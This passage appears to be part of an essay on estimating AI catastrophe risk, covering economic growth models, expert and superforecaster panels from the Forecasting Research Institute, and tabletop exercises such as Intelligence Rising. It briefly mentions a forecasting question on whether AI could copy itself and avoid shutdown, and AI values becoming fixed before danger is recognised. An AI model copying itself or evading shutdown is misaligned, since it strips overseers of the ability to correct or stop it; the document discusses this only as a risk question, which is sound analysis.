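Faster growth can make society safer by getting it through the dangerous period sooner. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of a catastrophe is about 9.5% over 100 years but only 4.9% over 50. This applies to ongoing dangers, such as existing nuclear weapons, but developing something new can be a separate danger. According to the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), doing the same risky experiments earlier doesn't change their total risk, but doing them faster can increase it. For example, if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, the total risk doubles even though the experiments take half as many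 years.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may be high. The abstract of their December 2024 version specifies a "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all technology alike, so the result doesn't show whether speeding up AI alone would be safe. The result also has exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration itself adds to the risk. AI could easily be such a case, since faster development leaves less time to test each system. In Aschenbrenner's original *Existential Risk and Growth*, catastrophe may even be unavoidable if risk rises steeply as the economy grows and research quickly becomes less productive.

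The main weakness of these models is that they assume society chooses its level of safety sensibly and as a whole. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that a lack of coordination could prevent this, and that AI's values might become fixed before people recognise the danger. One participant in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that fear of conquest can make countries spend money on dangerous technology however rich they are. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, describes the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that technology, not consumption, drives the worst risks. If so, giving up consumption might do little to reduce them.

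Some evidence suggests that people buy more safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of spending on health and the growth of research into alternative energy. But health care mostly protects the person who receives it, while anyone who pays to prevent an AI catastrophe also protects everyone else. A more relevant test would be whether AI companies devote a growing share of their computing power and staff to safety as their revenue rises.

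### Asking panels of forecasters

None of these equations has a term for elections, scandals or chief executives becoming alarmed. Panels of forecasters can consider such events, but it is often hard to tell how they did so.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about it. The two groups spent eight weeks discussing the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a near-permanent collapse by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%.

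Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. The other group barely changed its estimates, and the two groups' forecasts remained far apart.

The two groups disagreed mainly about how well society would respond, how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. The study doesn't measure how much each disagreement contributed to the gap between their estimates, but a simple calculation suggests that views on society's response can't explain all of it. If one group thought society had a 50% chance of failing to respond in time and the other thought 5%, that alone would make their estimates differ by a factor of 10, but the actual medians differed by a factor of more than 160.

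The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. The participants weren't a representative sample, because the institute chose them for their disagreement and found the worried group through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community.

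*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey that ended on 10 June. The institute's larger panel began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The survey asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

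| AI progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a far deadlier one could happen. Each forecaster's probability already includes the response that person expected, so we can't tell whether 10% means a small danger with a weak response or a large danger with a strong one. The published summary doesn't estimate how much any particular response would reduce the risk.

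The survey asked about one response, whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Experts who expected a later date argued that companies would voluntarily hold back dangerous models, or that governments would regulate how people use AI rather than its release. If AI companies fully automate their research before 2030, as Kokotajlo expects, a restriction that arrives in 2030 will come too late to influence that step.

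Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count under the survey's question because the models were already public. OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra wouldn't have counted either, since no government required it. A precise question is easier to score, but it can exclude real responses that differ slightly from the kind it specifies.

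People can know about a danger without treating it as urgent. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* presents a survey of people working in national security in which 87% thought AI could work out sensitive information from public or commercially available data, but only 6% ranked this among the top three threats. The paper also warns that policymakers aren't ready. Forecasters who assume that officials will act once they understand a risk should account for this gap.

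Some of the panel's forecasts will be testable soon. Its median expert predicted that losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI would reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. Those losses depend on how defenders respond as well as on attackers' capabilities. Accurate forecasts would therefore slightly increase confidence in the panel's judgement of ordinary responses, but not in its judgement of a catastrophe.

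### Acting it out

In a tabletop exercise, people play the president, the head of an AI company or the Chinese government, and a referee tells them what happens after each decision. The AI Futures Project used such exercises in preparing *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. The exercises can reveal reactions that a lone writer wouldn't think of. Someone playing the president may refuse to do what the plan requires, or two rivals may make a deal nobody expected.

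In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described 43 sessions of one AI game, *Intelligence Rising*. Players often reached international agreements, but these often proved fragile, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These are useful warnings for anyone designing a treaty, but they don't give real-world probabilities. If players reach an agreement in 30 games out of 40, that doesn't make a real agreement 75% likely, because the designers chose the rules and the referees decided what worked.

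Games also tend to leave out delays. A player can announce a new law in a minute, and the referee can put it into force on the next turn, while the EU's AI Act took years. Players also risk nothing by taking bold action, whereas a real president might lose an election and a real chief executive might be fired. Designers could make games more realistic by adding waiting times based on past cases and giving each player private goals, such as staying in office.

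Forecasters can test an exercise by repeating it with different players and referees to see which results recur, or by comparing it with a later crisis. From January to August 2019, American officials took part in Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a flu pandemic that began in China. They found that agencies were unsure who was in charge and that states struggled to get supplies. Both problems recurred within months, when COVID-19 arrived. The exercise predicted the weaknesses in the response quite well, but officials hadn't fixed them in time.
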